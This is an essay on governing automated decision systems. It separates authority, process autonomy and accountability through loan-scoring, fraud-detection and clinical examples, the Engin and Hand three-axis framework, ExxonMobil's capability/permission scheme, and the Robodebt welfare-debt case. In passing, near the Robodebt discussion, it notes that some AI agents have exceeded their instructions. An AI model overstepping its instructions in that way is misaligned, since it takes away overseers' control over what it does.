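# Separating authority, autonomy and accountability in governing automated systems

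## The three terms and what their independence would mean

Banks, benefits agencies and carmakers now use software to make many decisions that clerks, officials and drivers used to make. Whoever writes the rules for these systems faces three questions, usually labelled authority, autonomy and accountability: who has the right to decide, how far the system acts without human direction, and who answers for the result. Philosophers have written most about authority, engineers about autonomy, and scholars of public administration about accountability, so their vocabularies differ, and people often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

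A woman applies to a bank for a £10,000 loan, and the bank runs her records through a program that estimates how likely she is to repay. The bank might let a loan officer decide using the estimate. It might have the program send her a refusal the same night, which a clerk can reverse if she complains. Or it might let the program refuse her with no employee able to change the result.

Authority, autonomy and accountability can vary separately. Suppose a loan officer has the power to decide applications, but she handles 200 files a day and has never departed from a program's estimate. In practice, the program settles the outcome. Suppose also that a regulator can make a fully automated bank defend any refusal, and fine it for a bad one, while her bank has no such regulator. Then only the applicant refused by the fully automated bank can get an explanation, even though no human made that decision.

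### Authority

*Formal authority* is the legal or organisational power to make a given decision. *Effective authority* is the power to settle the outcome in practice. The loan officer with 200 files has formal authority but very little effective authority. The bank's directors gave her formal authority by *delegation*, which means passing someone a task together with some authority to perform it. She lacks *ability*, meaning the skill, information, time and means that a task needs. With two minutes per file, she could hardly question the program's output even if she wanted to.

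*Legitimate authority* is authority that its holder is entitled to exercise, judged by more than legal title. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) makes a related distinction between authority in the normative sense and de facto authority, which a state has when people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to rule. Effective authority, as defined above, doesn't require that belief. The loan officer may think the program has no right to decide anything and still follow it to save time. The entry also distinguishes theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A credit estimate is at most a candidate for theoretical authority, but banks give it a larger role when they refuse loans based on it.

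In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. The core of his answer, the service conception, is the normal justification thesis: A has authority over B if B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives than by working from those reasons directly. Raz adds that directives should rest on reasons that apply to the subject anyway (the dependence thesis), and that a directive replaces some of those reasons in the subject's deliberation instead of being added to them (the preemption thesis). He makes an exception where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well, as it may in choosing one's friends.

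On this account, authority varies by person and subject. An agency can have authority over one person but not over her better-informed neighbour, or on tax but not on diet, and legal title alone does not establish it. Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, a condition Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A loan officer who cannot see how the program reaches its estimates or how often it errs would find this condition hard to meet. Critics also think the thesis counts too many authorities as legitimate. The encyclopedia entry describes Thomas Christiano's case of an opponent of the Nazis who takes a job running their weapons factory because his incompetence will slow production. He best follows his own reasons by doing as the Nazis direct, but it seems perverse to conclude that they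 have authority over him. Helping someone follow their own reasons is therefore probably not enough for legitimacy, and a program's accuracy would not be enough either.

### Autonomy

*Process autonomy* is how far a system runs without human intervention or approval. Engineers have been dividing it into levels for almost fifty years. The best-known scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlling underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms.

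The version in common use has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action in time. From level 7 it acts by itself. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports on request, and at level 9 it reports only when its own program determines that it should. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A bank could fully automate gathering records and still stop at level 4 for choosing an action.

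The scale is a flawed measure of autonomy. Cummings (2014) observes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that it mainly addresses who has the authority to make the final decision. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in the information that reaches the human, which matters mostly for holding someone to account later. If autonomy and authority rise together in systems rated on this scale, the scale itself may be producing the correlation.

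*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, takes a different starting point. Its subject is AI agents, meaning software built around one or more AI models that takes actions in some environment, such as a web browser. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which developers design it to act without its user's involvement, and it sorts agents by the role left to the user:

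- **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- **Collaborator.** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any moment.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take the controls.
- **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action.
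- **Observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. It illustrates this with one research assignment, carried out at all five levels by the same model with the same tools. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. The distinction is convincing conceptually, but the essay's proposal for measuring autonomy is harder to reconcile with it. An evaluator would first run the agent with no help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent passes an accuracy threshold. But an agent may fail the unassisted round because it lacks skill or because its developers told it to wait for approval, and the evaluator could not tell which from the threshold alone.

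*Self-direction* is how far a system chooses its own steps or intermediate goals. A rule that refuses every applicant with an income under £15,000 can run all night unsupervised, so it has full process autonomy but no self-direction. The essay has a similar example of an agent that can use only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. The essay's term for this is low "agency", a related idea that also depends on the tools an agent can use. The reverse is also possible. An agent might decide which of an applicant's records to check, and in what order, but still need a signature before each check.

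The distinction bears on authority. Whoever wrote the income rule decided the woman's case months before she applied. When a system chooses its own line of inquiry, its designers have decided much less in advance, so the bank's claim that it only applied its policy is less convincing.

### Accountability

People often use "accountable" as praise, meaning roughly open, fair and responsive. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, sets that use aside because nobody agrees on its standards. He instead defines accountability as a social relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a superior at work. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Actors, in his account, are people or organisations, so applying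 his definition to an automated system means identifying which person or organisation must do the explaining.

Each part of the definition excludes something. A bank that publishes how its scoring program works is transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable until a specific forum takes up the information and questions the bank. A complaints line that explains every refusal does not meet the definition if no consequences can follow. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The definition also excludes orders, budgets and regulations, because they control conduct beforehand without requiring anyone to justify it.

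Delegation and accountability run in opposite directions along the same chain. In a parliamentary system, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and each delegate answers to whoever delegated to them. The chain works badly when many people each contribute a little to an outcome, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding accountable the organisation as a whole, its head, any member at random, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens thinks the last option is the most morally adequate, but it is also the one that requires someone to trace the contributions. A scoring program adds contributions from its developer, the firm that supplied the data and the manager who chose the cut-off.

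*Causal responsibility* is how much an actor's own choices contributed to an outcome. It is easily confused with accountability because forums spend so much time trying to determine it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen's description of accountability as including establishing facts and assigning causality. But the actor remains accountable to the forum whatever it finds about causation. A minister answers to parliament for a mistake by a junior official she has never met, even though her own choices may have contributed almost nothing to it.

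*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise bear its consequences. It can exist without accountability, and the reverse is also true. A bank that settles a claim out of court on confidential terms pays without explaining itself to anyone, while an ombudsman's inquiry can obtain a full explanation without the bank having to pay anything.

### Three senses of independence

"Independent" can mean three things: that two quantities can be defined separately, that they do not tend to vary together, or that the right value of one does not depend on the other. Height and weight are independent only in the first sense, because taller people tend to weigh more and a healthy weight depends on height.

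**Conceptual independence** holds if no term's definition contains another. It can be tested by writing out the definitions, describing a case for every combination of values, and looking for contradictions. Process autonomy and authority nearly fail this test, because running "without human approval" is part of the definition of process autonomy, and approving something is an exercise of authority. Formal authority passes because it is a standing power. A clerk who can reverse refusals keeps that power even if she has not touched one in a year and the system runs without her. Effective authority is harder to separate from process autonomy, since whatever runs uninterrupted tends to settle the outcome. The case of the officer with 200 files shows that they can be separated, because the program needs her approval for every loan but still settles the outcome.

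Philosophers have an older dispute about how authority relates to accountability. Stephen Darwall holds that each can be defined in terms of the other. To have authority over someone is to have the standing to demand compliance, and whoever fails to comply is accountable for it. He argues against Raz using the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following her instructions. Raz's thesis seems to give her authority over the client, yet he owes her no account if he ignores her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz replies that a power to impose duties does not have to come with a right to rule. Even if Darwall is right, his view only makes the person under authority accountable to the person who holds it. The loan applicant wants the bank, which holds the authority, to be accountable to somebody else, and Darwall's view does not establish that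 it is.

A smaller overlap seems to me harder to argue away.

Bovens's definition of accountability includes some authority, because the forum must be able to question the actor and pass judgement. This authority is separate from the authority to decide the loan only while the forum takes no part in that decision. But Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences, and a regulator that can block a refusal shares the power to decide the loan.

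**Empirical independence** holds if the three vary separately in practice. Under strict statistical independence, knowing a system's process autonomy would tell an observer nothing about how accountable anyone is for it. Engin and Hand (2025) propose governing AI along these three axes in *Toward Adaptive Categories*. They claim only that the axes are separable in theory, and they expect them to correlate in practice. Researchers can test for independence by checking whether the three vary together across many systems, or better, by changing one and observing the others. If a bank removes the clerk's approval step and customers then find nobody who can explain a refusal, accountability has fallen as autonomy has risen. A single odd case proves that a combination can occur, but it is weak evidence of how common the combination is, especially if the case became famous because something went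 wrong.

Authority, autonomy and accountability have **normative independence** if the right level of each does not depend on the levels of the other two. The test is to change one, keep the rest of the case fixed, and ask whether the right level of another changes. Suppose a bank removes the clerk who could reverse refusals. Anyone who thinks the bank should then give applicants a fuller explanation has accepted a dependence. So has anyone who thinks it unfair to blame the officer with 200 files, because the complaint is that she would answer for more than she had the authority and ability to control. Liability may follow another principle. A legislature might make the bank pay for every wrongful refusal, whoever or whatever made it, because the bank can best afford the cost or prevent the error. Blame could then depend on authority even though the duty to pay did not.

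### The eight combinations

Rating each variable as high or low gives eight combinations. Authority is high where the system's output settles the individual case in practice, and low where a person's judgement does. Process autonomy is high where the system runs from start to finish without human intervention or approval. Accountability is high where an identifiable person or organisation must explain the outcome to a forum that can impose consequences. These ratings are crude, and the authority column records only effective authority. A system that settles cases without legal power to do so therefore gets the same authority rating as one with statutory power, and the difference has to go in a note beside the case.

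| | Authority of the system | Process autonomy | Accountability | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | High | |
| 2 | High | High | Low | |
| 3 | High | Low | High | |
| 4 | High | Low | Low | |
| 5 | Low | High | High | |
| 6 | Low | High | Low | |
| 7 | Low | Low | High | |
| 8 | Low | Low | Low | |

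## The proposal to govern AI along three separate axes

Most rules for AI sort systems into categories. The European Union's AI Act has four tiers of risk, from banned uses down to unregulated ones, and engineers distinguish systems with a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Engin and Hand argue that such labels are too coarse. The same language model may summarise articles for one customer and support clinical decisions for another, and no single label would fit both uses. Engin and Hand propose instead to place each deployment on three continuous axes, called decision authority, process autonomy and accountability configuration. Engin (2025) gives the fullest account of the axes in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, which she revised in March 2026.

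Regulators would still use categories under this proposal, but would define them by cut-offs on the axes. Doctors similarly measure body mass index on a continuous scale and call people overweight from 25 and obese from 30. Lenders also score borrowers on a continuous scale, and move the cut-off as the economy changes. Engin and Hand warn against moving cut-offs too often, because firms would not know which rules applied to them.

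The AI Act's high-risk tier includes systems with quite different positions on the three axes. According to Engin, it covers diagnostic software that analyses scans largely unaided while a doctor keeps the final decision. It also covers recruitment software that has more authority over who passes a screening but works from structured inputs and explicit criteria.

### What the axes measure

*Decision authority* is the division of decision-making power between people and software. At one end the software only advises, and at the other it has the right to decide independently within a defined domain. Engin places medical diagnosis towards the human end, automated trading towards the AI end and content curation in between.

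Engin's paper describes *process autonomy* both as operation without human intervention and as self-directed action. A fixed rule that runs unattended fits only the first description.

*Accountability configuration* is the distribution of responsibility for outcomes. Engin draws this axis, like the other two, from human-dominant to AI-dominant, but it is hard to say what the AI end could be, because Bovens's actors are people or organisations, and a program cannot pay a fine or lose its job. Engin's healthcare example suggests a better reading, in which the axis runs from one responsible party to many. A clinician answers for an early diagnostic tool almost alone, whereas developers, hospitals, regulators and clinicians share responsibility for an advanced one. Even then, a position on the axis doesn't show how accountable anyone is, since four organisations that each answer to a court are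 more accountable than one clinician who answers to nobody.

### From flagging payments to declining them

Engin and Hand illustrate the axes with a financial algorithm that runs with high process autonomy. They consider this autonomy acceptable when the algorithm flags possible fraud for people to review, provided the lines of accountability are clear. They think it needs stronger safeguards when it declines transactions automatically.

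For example, suppose the program scans a million card payments a day and flags 2,000, of which 500 are fraudulent. Twenty analysts review 100 flags each and release the 1,500 genuine payments. The bank then connects the program directly to its payment system, so it now refuses every flagged payment, including the 1,500 genuine ones. A test of the program's accuracy could not detect this change, because three in four flags are wrong under both arrangements.

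The example is supposed to show authority changing while autonomy stays the same, but whether it does depends on what counts as the system. The scanning program ran without human help both before and after the analysts left, so its process autonomy stayed high. The whole process from payment to refusal lost a human approval step, so its autonomy rose along with its authority. Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four functions, which makes the ambiguity easier to see. Gathering and analysing information were automatic all along, while choosing an action and carrying it out became automatic only when the analysts left.

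Engin uses the narrower boundary when she returns to fraud detection in her revision. She writes that many financial institutions give AI systems considerable autonomy in detecting fraud but tightly limit what those systems may decide, because competition encourages greater autonomy while regulation restricts authority. She calls such mismatches "governance asymmetries" and considers them normal.

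Engin and Hand give a clearer example of separation from clinical decision support. A hospital introduces a program as an adviser, and clinicians gradually come to trust it so much that they rarely override it. Clinicians must still approve every recommendation, so process autonomy and formal authority have not changed, but effective authority has moved to the program. The hospital designed its accountability arrangements for an adviser, so they are now inadequate even though nobody has altered the software.

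### Thresholds

In this framework, a threshold is a point at which an organisation needs a different kind of oversight because the existing kind is no longer sufficient. Engin names four primary thresholds and three secondary ones.

| Threshold | What changes | Axis |
|---|---|---|
| Verification to delegation (primary) | People stop checking every output and check samples | Process autonomy |
| Process to outcome (primary) | Trust comes to depend on tested results, because nobody can fully follow the workings | Authority and autonomy |
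| Information to authority (primary) | The system goes from informing decisions to making them | Decision authority |
| Individual to collective (primary) | Several systems interact, and their joint behaviour needs oversight | All three |
| Direct to indirect supervision (secondary) | Staff stop supervising the work itself and monitor its limits | Process autonomy |
| Institutional to public (secondary) | The public deals with the system, so the agency's own confidence in it is not enough | No single axis, but it bears on accountability |
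| Operational to strategic (secondary) | Many small outputs begin to shape policy, as when predictive policing alters a force's priorities | Authority and accountability |

The bank crossed the information-to-authority threshold when it connected the program to its payment system. It could also have crossed the verification-to-delegation threshold while its analysts were still in place. Suppose flags rise tenfold to 20,000 a day and the analysts can still check only 2,000, chosen at random. A fault that affects ten customers then has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing the sample entirely. Random sampling estimates the overall error rate well but often misses rare faults. Engin therefore recommends triggers that send unusual cases for full review, as well as sampling rates that change with the system's performance.

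Organisations also move back across thresholds. Engin reports that several large platforms handed most content moderation to AI, then restored human oversight after false positives damaged trust. She adds that hospitals often scaled back automated sepsis alerts when staff developed alert fatigue. She treats these reversals as a sensible response to lost trust, and they are evidence against the idea that systems naturally progress towards more autonomy.

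None of the seven thresholds concerns accountability alone. In most of them, authority or autonomy changes first, and accountability has to be strengthened in response. But accountability can also fall while the other two stay the same. For example, a government might abolish the ombudsman who hears complaints about the bank, or the only employee who understands the program might resign. The framework can record such a loss on its accountability axis, but it has no threshold to warn of it.

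### Orthogonal in theory, correlated in practice

Engin calls the axes "theoretically orthogonal", meaning that they are conceptually independent, so it is possible to move along one without moving along another. She illustrates this with a chart of sectors, in which financial technology firms automate their processes but leave decisions to people, while regulators delegate routine decisions to AI but keep tight control of the process. The chart is only an illustration, so it shows that these combinations are imaginable but provides no evidence of how common they are.

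Engin and Hand expect the axes to be correlated in practice, and they illustrate this with a hypothetical AI system for dispatching emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make most decisions, and it is clear who answers for them. As the city expands its use, the system acts more often in real time, and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers. Engin regards the axes shifting together like this as a warning sign when nobody oversees each one separately.

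Both authors want stronger safeguards when a program declines payments, which makes the right level of accountability depend on the program's authority. Engin also wants people's rights to contest a decision to grow with the AI's authority over it. Neither author claims that the right level on one axis can be chosen without considering the others.

The claim that the three axes are orthogonal is about definitions, so no data on correlations could refute it. The thresholds, which Engin offers as predictions of where oversight will run into difficulty, are easier to test. But a fair test would have to establish which side of a threshold a system was on before anything went wrong, because if researchers inferred the crossing from the failure, the prediction could never be false. Engin acknowledges that validated measures of the three axes do not yet exist and that no longitudinal study has tested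 the framework on real deployments. The case for it is conceptual so far, since she built it from existing literature and her own experience of governance work.

Engin and Hand suggest that a hospital could record how often clinicians override a diagnostic program, how quickly the program responds to unexpected inputs, and when technical and medical teams hand responsibility to each other. The override rate is the most useful of these measures, but it is ambiguous. Suppose clinicians reverse 2% of recommendations. If the program is wrong in 2% of cases and they find exactly those, they are exercising real judgement. If it is wrong in 10% of cases and they find a fifth of the errors, the program's recommendation stands in most of the cases it gets wrong. An auditor could distinguish the two situations by planting cases with known answers among the real ones.

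### A design rule for responsibility, authority and ability

Researchers on highly automated cars, in which driver and software share control, have proposed a rule that seems to contradict the claim of orthogonality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Each term stands for a share of a task. Nobody should be responsible for more of the task than they have authority to control, or have authority over more of it than they can handle. The rule extends the double bind between authority and responsibility that David Woods and other safety researchers had described.

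The three quantities can be separate even though the rule links them, because the rule concerns how people should design systems. For example, a loan officer might have time to examine 30% of her files properly, while her bank gives her the power to decide 60% of them and blames her for errors in 90%. She has more responsibility than authority and more authority than ability, so the bank has broken both halves of the rule. If the definitions of the three quantities ruled this case out, describing it would be a contradiction, but the description makes sense.

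If each quantity is either present or absent, there are eight possible combinations. Four satisfy the rule: none of the three, ability alone, ability with authority, and all three together. Only half of all the combinations that include responsibility also include authority, but in the four that satisfy the rule, responsibility never occurs without authority. So if every designer followed the rule, an observer would find responsibility and authority correlated in practice, even though their definitions had nothing in common. This correlation would be evidence of good design and would not count against Engin's conceptual claim.

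Designers sometimes deliberately break the rule that authority should not exceed ability. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, the car could take control in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. The law at the time required the driver to keep the authority to override the car, so for those few seconds the driver had more authority than ability.

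The rule is more convincing for blame than for accountability. Even if the bank should not blame the loan officer for files she had no time to read, it could still be fair to make her explain what happened to them. "I had two minutes for each file" is a good answer, and a regulator may need to hear it to find out who set her workload.

### Entitlement and influence on a single axis

A more damaging objection is that the authority axis measures more than one thing. Engin defines authority as the legitimate entitlement to act or decide, but she introduces the axis as the way decision-making is allocated between people and AI. Engin and Hand also count influence as authority when they describe the trusted clinical program in the example as having high authority "de facto".

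A program could therefore have equally high authority in two hospitals for different reasons. One hospital's board has authorised the program to order routine scans without a doctor's approval. The other hospital requires a doctor to approve every scan, but its doctors are so busy that they approve whatever the program suggests. The first hospital's board could reduce the program's authority by withdrawing the authorisation, while the second hospital would have to give its doctors more time or fewer cases.

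Engin partly answers this by saying that the axis concerns the conditions under which an allocation of authority is legitimate, auditable and open to revision. An allocation then has a position on the axis, and its legitimacy is a separate judgement about that position. This deals with entitlement, but the axis still does not distinguish the two hospitals. To do that, the framework would need separate axes for formal and effective authority. The objection therefore succeeds against a single authority axis, but it does not show that authority is inseparable from autonomy or accountability, because neither new axis would coincide with those.

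Splitting the axis would still miss transfers of power from one group of people to another. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, discuss COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that American judges have used in decisions about detaining defendants before trial. They argue that its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. An axis running from human to AI would record this as a shift towards AI, but a defendant who wants to challenge the program's assumptions needs to know that some of the judge's power went to a company.

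### Whether legitimate authority already includes accountability

Engin defines authority as legitimate entitlement. If power is legitimate only when its holder must answer for using it, then nobody could have authority without accountability. Yet Engin describes authority without accountability as part of the central challenge in governing AI agents.

This argument requires "legitimate" to mean morally permissible in fact, which is how Stone and Mittelstadt use the word. Social scientists who follow Max Weber call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is, so by their definition an unaccountable ruler could easily be legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, among others, for the point that public support leaves open which criteria a power-holder must meet. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct became public.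 Similarly, a survey in which customers approve of a bank's program would not show that the bank is entitled to use it.

One reply begins with three questions about power that Stone and Mittelstadt attribute to the philosopher Seth Lazar: whether the appropriate person holds it, whether they exercise it in the correct way, and whether they use it for the right ends. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that legitimacy concerns the first question, who holds power. Transparency and ways of contesting a decision belong to the second, how power is exercised, and so, on this scheme, does much of accountability. They give the example of someone who would manage a friend's money much better than the friend does. She would be careful and fair, but that doesn't entitle her to take over, and it seems that offering to account for every penny wouldn't either.

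The example supports the view that accountability is not enough to make power legitimate. The objection, however, only needs accountability to be necessary, and whether it is depends on the theory of legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three:

- **Consent.** Power is legitimate if the people under it agreed voluntarily and knew what they were agreeing to. Someone can knowingly let a friend choose her holiday without asking for reasons, so consent does not seem to require accountability.
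- **Public reason.** On John Rawls's account, power must follow a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. This requires a justification that people could accept, though not obviously a forum that can question the power-holder.
- **Democratic authorisation.** Citizens must have equal influence over collective decisions. Drawing on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that representatives have to remain beholden to the people, which takes accountability mechanisms such as regular elections and appeals.

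They are most optimistic about democratic authorisation. They think consent suits only low-stakes systems, because people often cannot understand an automated decision system or cannot reasonably avoid it. Public reason works best for constitutional fundamentals but leaves too many detailed questions open, such as how many wrongful detentions to accept for each crime prevented. They also think different kinds of power may need different kinds of legitimation. Demanding an appeals process would be odd for a friend's choice of holiday, but much less odd for a decision to keep someone in jail.

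Where democratic authorisation is the right test, the objection holds for legitimate authority, which cannot then exist without accountability. Formal and effective authority still can. A statute can give an agency the power to decide claims and exempt it from every court, and a program can settle thousands of claims with nobody answering for them. To call either arrangement illegitimate, a critic must first be able to describe the power without assuming that anyone answers for it. The axes can therefore remain conceptually separate if the authority axis records formal or effective power. Legitimacy would then be a further judgement that depends partly on the position on the accountability axis.

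### Schemes with other axes

Some recent authors have chosen two axes instead of three. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that separates what an AI agent can do from what the company allows it to do. Capability runs from C1, for simple tools such as pattern-recognition models, to C5, for agents that could run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5:

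- **A1:** the agent performs a bounded task each time a person calls it.
- **A2:** it gives advice, and people carry out any action.
- **A3:** it acts under supervision, with approval, reversibility or some other safeguard.
- **A4:** it pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- **A5:** it makes and executes decisions within policies that people set in advance.

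Reviewers rate the agent's capability first. The rating sets a ceiling on permission, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. Reviewers then choose a permission level within that ceiling at which the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level, A1, is too risky, the developers must redesign the application. The ceiling allows 15 of the 25 possible pairs of capability and permission levels. It is essentially the second half of the rule from automated driving, that authority should not exceed ability.

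Zheng and colleagues report two of the company's own deployments. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate its capability C4 but limit its permission to A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. They rate its capability C3 and limit its permission to A2, partly because nobody can undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. The cases show that a company can hold permission below capability, but the paper gives no error or incident rates for either system, so it is unclear whether doing so reduced harm.

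The ceiling also works poorly for simple automation. The bank's fraud program would probably count as C1, which limits it to A1, where it may act only when a person calls it. Yet a bank can easily let such a program decline payments all night. A scale of reasoning and planning is therefore a poor guide to how much process autonomy is technically possible.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use the five user roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as their autonomy axis. Their other axis is agency, meaning what a system can perceive and affect. At the lowest level, an agent only reasons about text someone gives it. The next levels add safe local tools and then read-only access to outside sources. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as writing a draft case note, and at level 5 it can make payments or submit final documents.

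Safin and Balta call the axes orthogonal but also "coupled", which resembles Engin's position. An agent that scans new laws and posts briefings can have high autonomy and low agency, while one that changes official records one command at a time has low autonomy and high agency. But greater autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct mistakes, so Safin and Balta think designers should usually restrict an autonomous agent's agency. They draw curves showing which combinations are equally viable, but concede that the curves are qualitative and that applying them to real deployments needs further empirical work.

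One worked example is a public body's system for sorting incoming documents and emailing them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but as the classifier became more accurate, they chose to send only low-confidence items to an expert. They accepted this partly because the person who received a misdirected document could correct the mistake. The same reasoning would not apply to the bank, where errors affect customers, who cannot reverse them.

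Without an authority axis, Safin and Balta's scheme would record the bank's move from flagging to declining mainly as an increase in autonomy, because the user would go from approving consequential actions to only observing them. Agency might also rise, depending on how hard a refusal is to undo. A shopper whose card is declined can try another, but a traveller stopped at a ticket barrier may miss her train.

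Neither scheme has an axis for accountability. Safin and Balta treat it as one of the requirements that limit a design. Zheng and colleagues build it into permission, which they describe as the level of accountability an organisation is willing to assume. A bank that gives its program broad permission but accepts little accountability for it would be hard to place in their scheme, because a high permission level already implies that the bank has accepted the accountability.

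## Robodebt: automated debt notices without legal power

A permission scheme such as ExxonMobil's assumes that the organisation has the power it gives its software. Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's federal government ran an automated system, publicly known as Robodebt, that demanded repayment of welfare benefits without a proper legal basis. The system had a great deal of effective authority because it settled outcomes for hundreds of thousands of people, but nobody had the formal authority to make those demands.

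### From a tax record to a debt notice

The benefit a person can receive in Australia depends on her income in each fortnight, and she has to report that income to Centrelink, the government's payments agency. Robodebt compared these reports with tax records. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a judgment on a class action over the scheme, Justice Murphy describes how it worked:

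1. The program took a person's employment income for a past period, such as a year, from the records of the Australian Taxation Office.
2. It divided that income evenly over the fortnights in the period, 26 for a full year.
3. It compared the averaged figure with the income she had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the comparison indicated an overpayment, it sent her a letter asking her to confirm or update her income by a deadline, and warning that the government would otherwise rely on the tax data.
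5. If she sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, it assumed that she had earned the averaged amount every fortnight and sent her a debt notice.

The Commonwealth could then recover the money from her tax refund or bank account, and add a penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$13,000 in all, then loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those months. If the tax record gives her wages as income for the whole year, the program spreads them evenly over 26 fortnights and counts $500 as earned in each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The program then calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits and bills her for $2,600 that she does not owe.

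A second woman earns the same wages in the same months, but claims benefits while she is working and reports no income. Centrelink really has overpaid her, by $450 a fortnight or $5,850 in total. The program bills her for $2,600, the same as the first woman, because they have the same annual income and number of fortnights on benefits. Entitlement depended on which fortnights someone worked, which cannot be determined from an annual total.

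Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister that the method could show overpayments where there were none.

The first woman could have avoided her bill by sending payslips, but this was often difficult because the letters sometimes concerned work from several years earlier. If she didn't reply, the program in effect treated her silence as evidence that her reports were false. Deanna Amato didn't reply because the letters went to her old address. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which took up her case, the government raised a debt of $2,754, including a penalty fee for not responding, and seized her tax refund before she knew the debt existed.

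In Murphy's account, the program sent the first letter, applied the assumption and issued the debt notice. Officials became involved mainly when a recipient supplied documents or asked for a review. Robodebt therefore had high process autonomy but no self-direction, because officials had fixed every step in advance. A clerk with a calculator could have produced the same $2,600 figure. Automation made it cheap to do this hundreds of thousands of times and to leave the checking to recipients. Unlike some AI agents, which have exceeded their instructions, the program did what officials had designed it to do, but those officials had exceeded their powers.

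### Why the demands were invalid

Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and on 27 November 2019 the Commonwealth consented to orders in her favour. Under the Social Security Act, a person owes a debt if they received a payment they were not entitled to. The orders stated that the demand was invalid because the decision-maker could not have been satisfied, on the information available, that Amato owed the amount claimed. Mondaq's *Robodebt, a government automated debt recovery system, is unlawful, Federal Court rules* reports that the notice used to take her tax refund was also unlawful. The court awarded her $92.06 in interest.

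The class action extended this reasoning to everyone in Amato's position. It settled on the first day of the trial, and Murphy made declarations, again with the Commonwealth's consent, that a debt decision was invalid if four conditions held:

- the person's benefit depended on her fortnightly income;
- the Commonwealth assumed that she had earned more in a fortnight than she had reported;
- it relied only on tax data, with no evidence that she had earned a constant wage and nothing else to support the assumption;
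- it had reached the assumed figure by averaging.

These declarations don't cover cases where there is evidence of a steady wage, so they don't ban all averaging. They also don't mention computers. An official who worked out the first woman's $2,600 by hand, from her tax record alone, would have made an equally invalid decision.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reached the same legal conclusion after 46 days of hearings and 115 witnesses. Its July 2023 report found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Act's rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

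Some debts were accurate but raised without legal power. In the class action, the Commonwealth argued that it could keep certain payments because the recipients had been overpaid. Some recipients did later send in payslips showing that they owed at least as much as the government had taken. The original demands were still invalid because their validity depended on what the department knew when it made them, and it did not yet have the payslips.

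### Debts, refunds and compensation

The sums below come from Murphy's judgment and from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), in which Justice Beach approved a second settlement.

| | Amount (A$) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted | At least 1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money it recovered on those debts | About 751 million | About 381,000 |
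| First settlement, June 2021 | 112 million | About 394,000 |
| Second settlement, June 2026 | Up to 548.5 million | About 116,000 registered |

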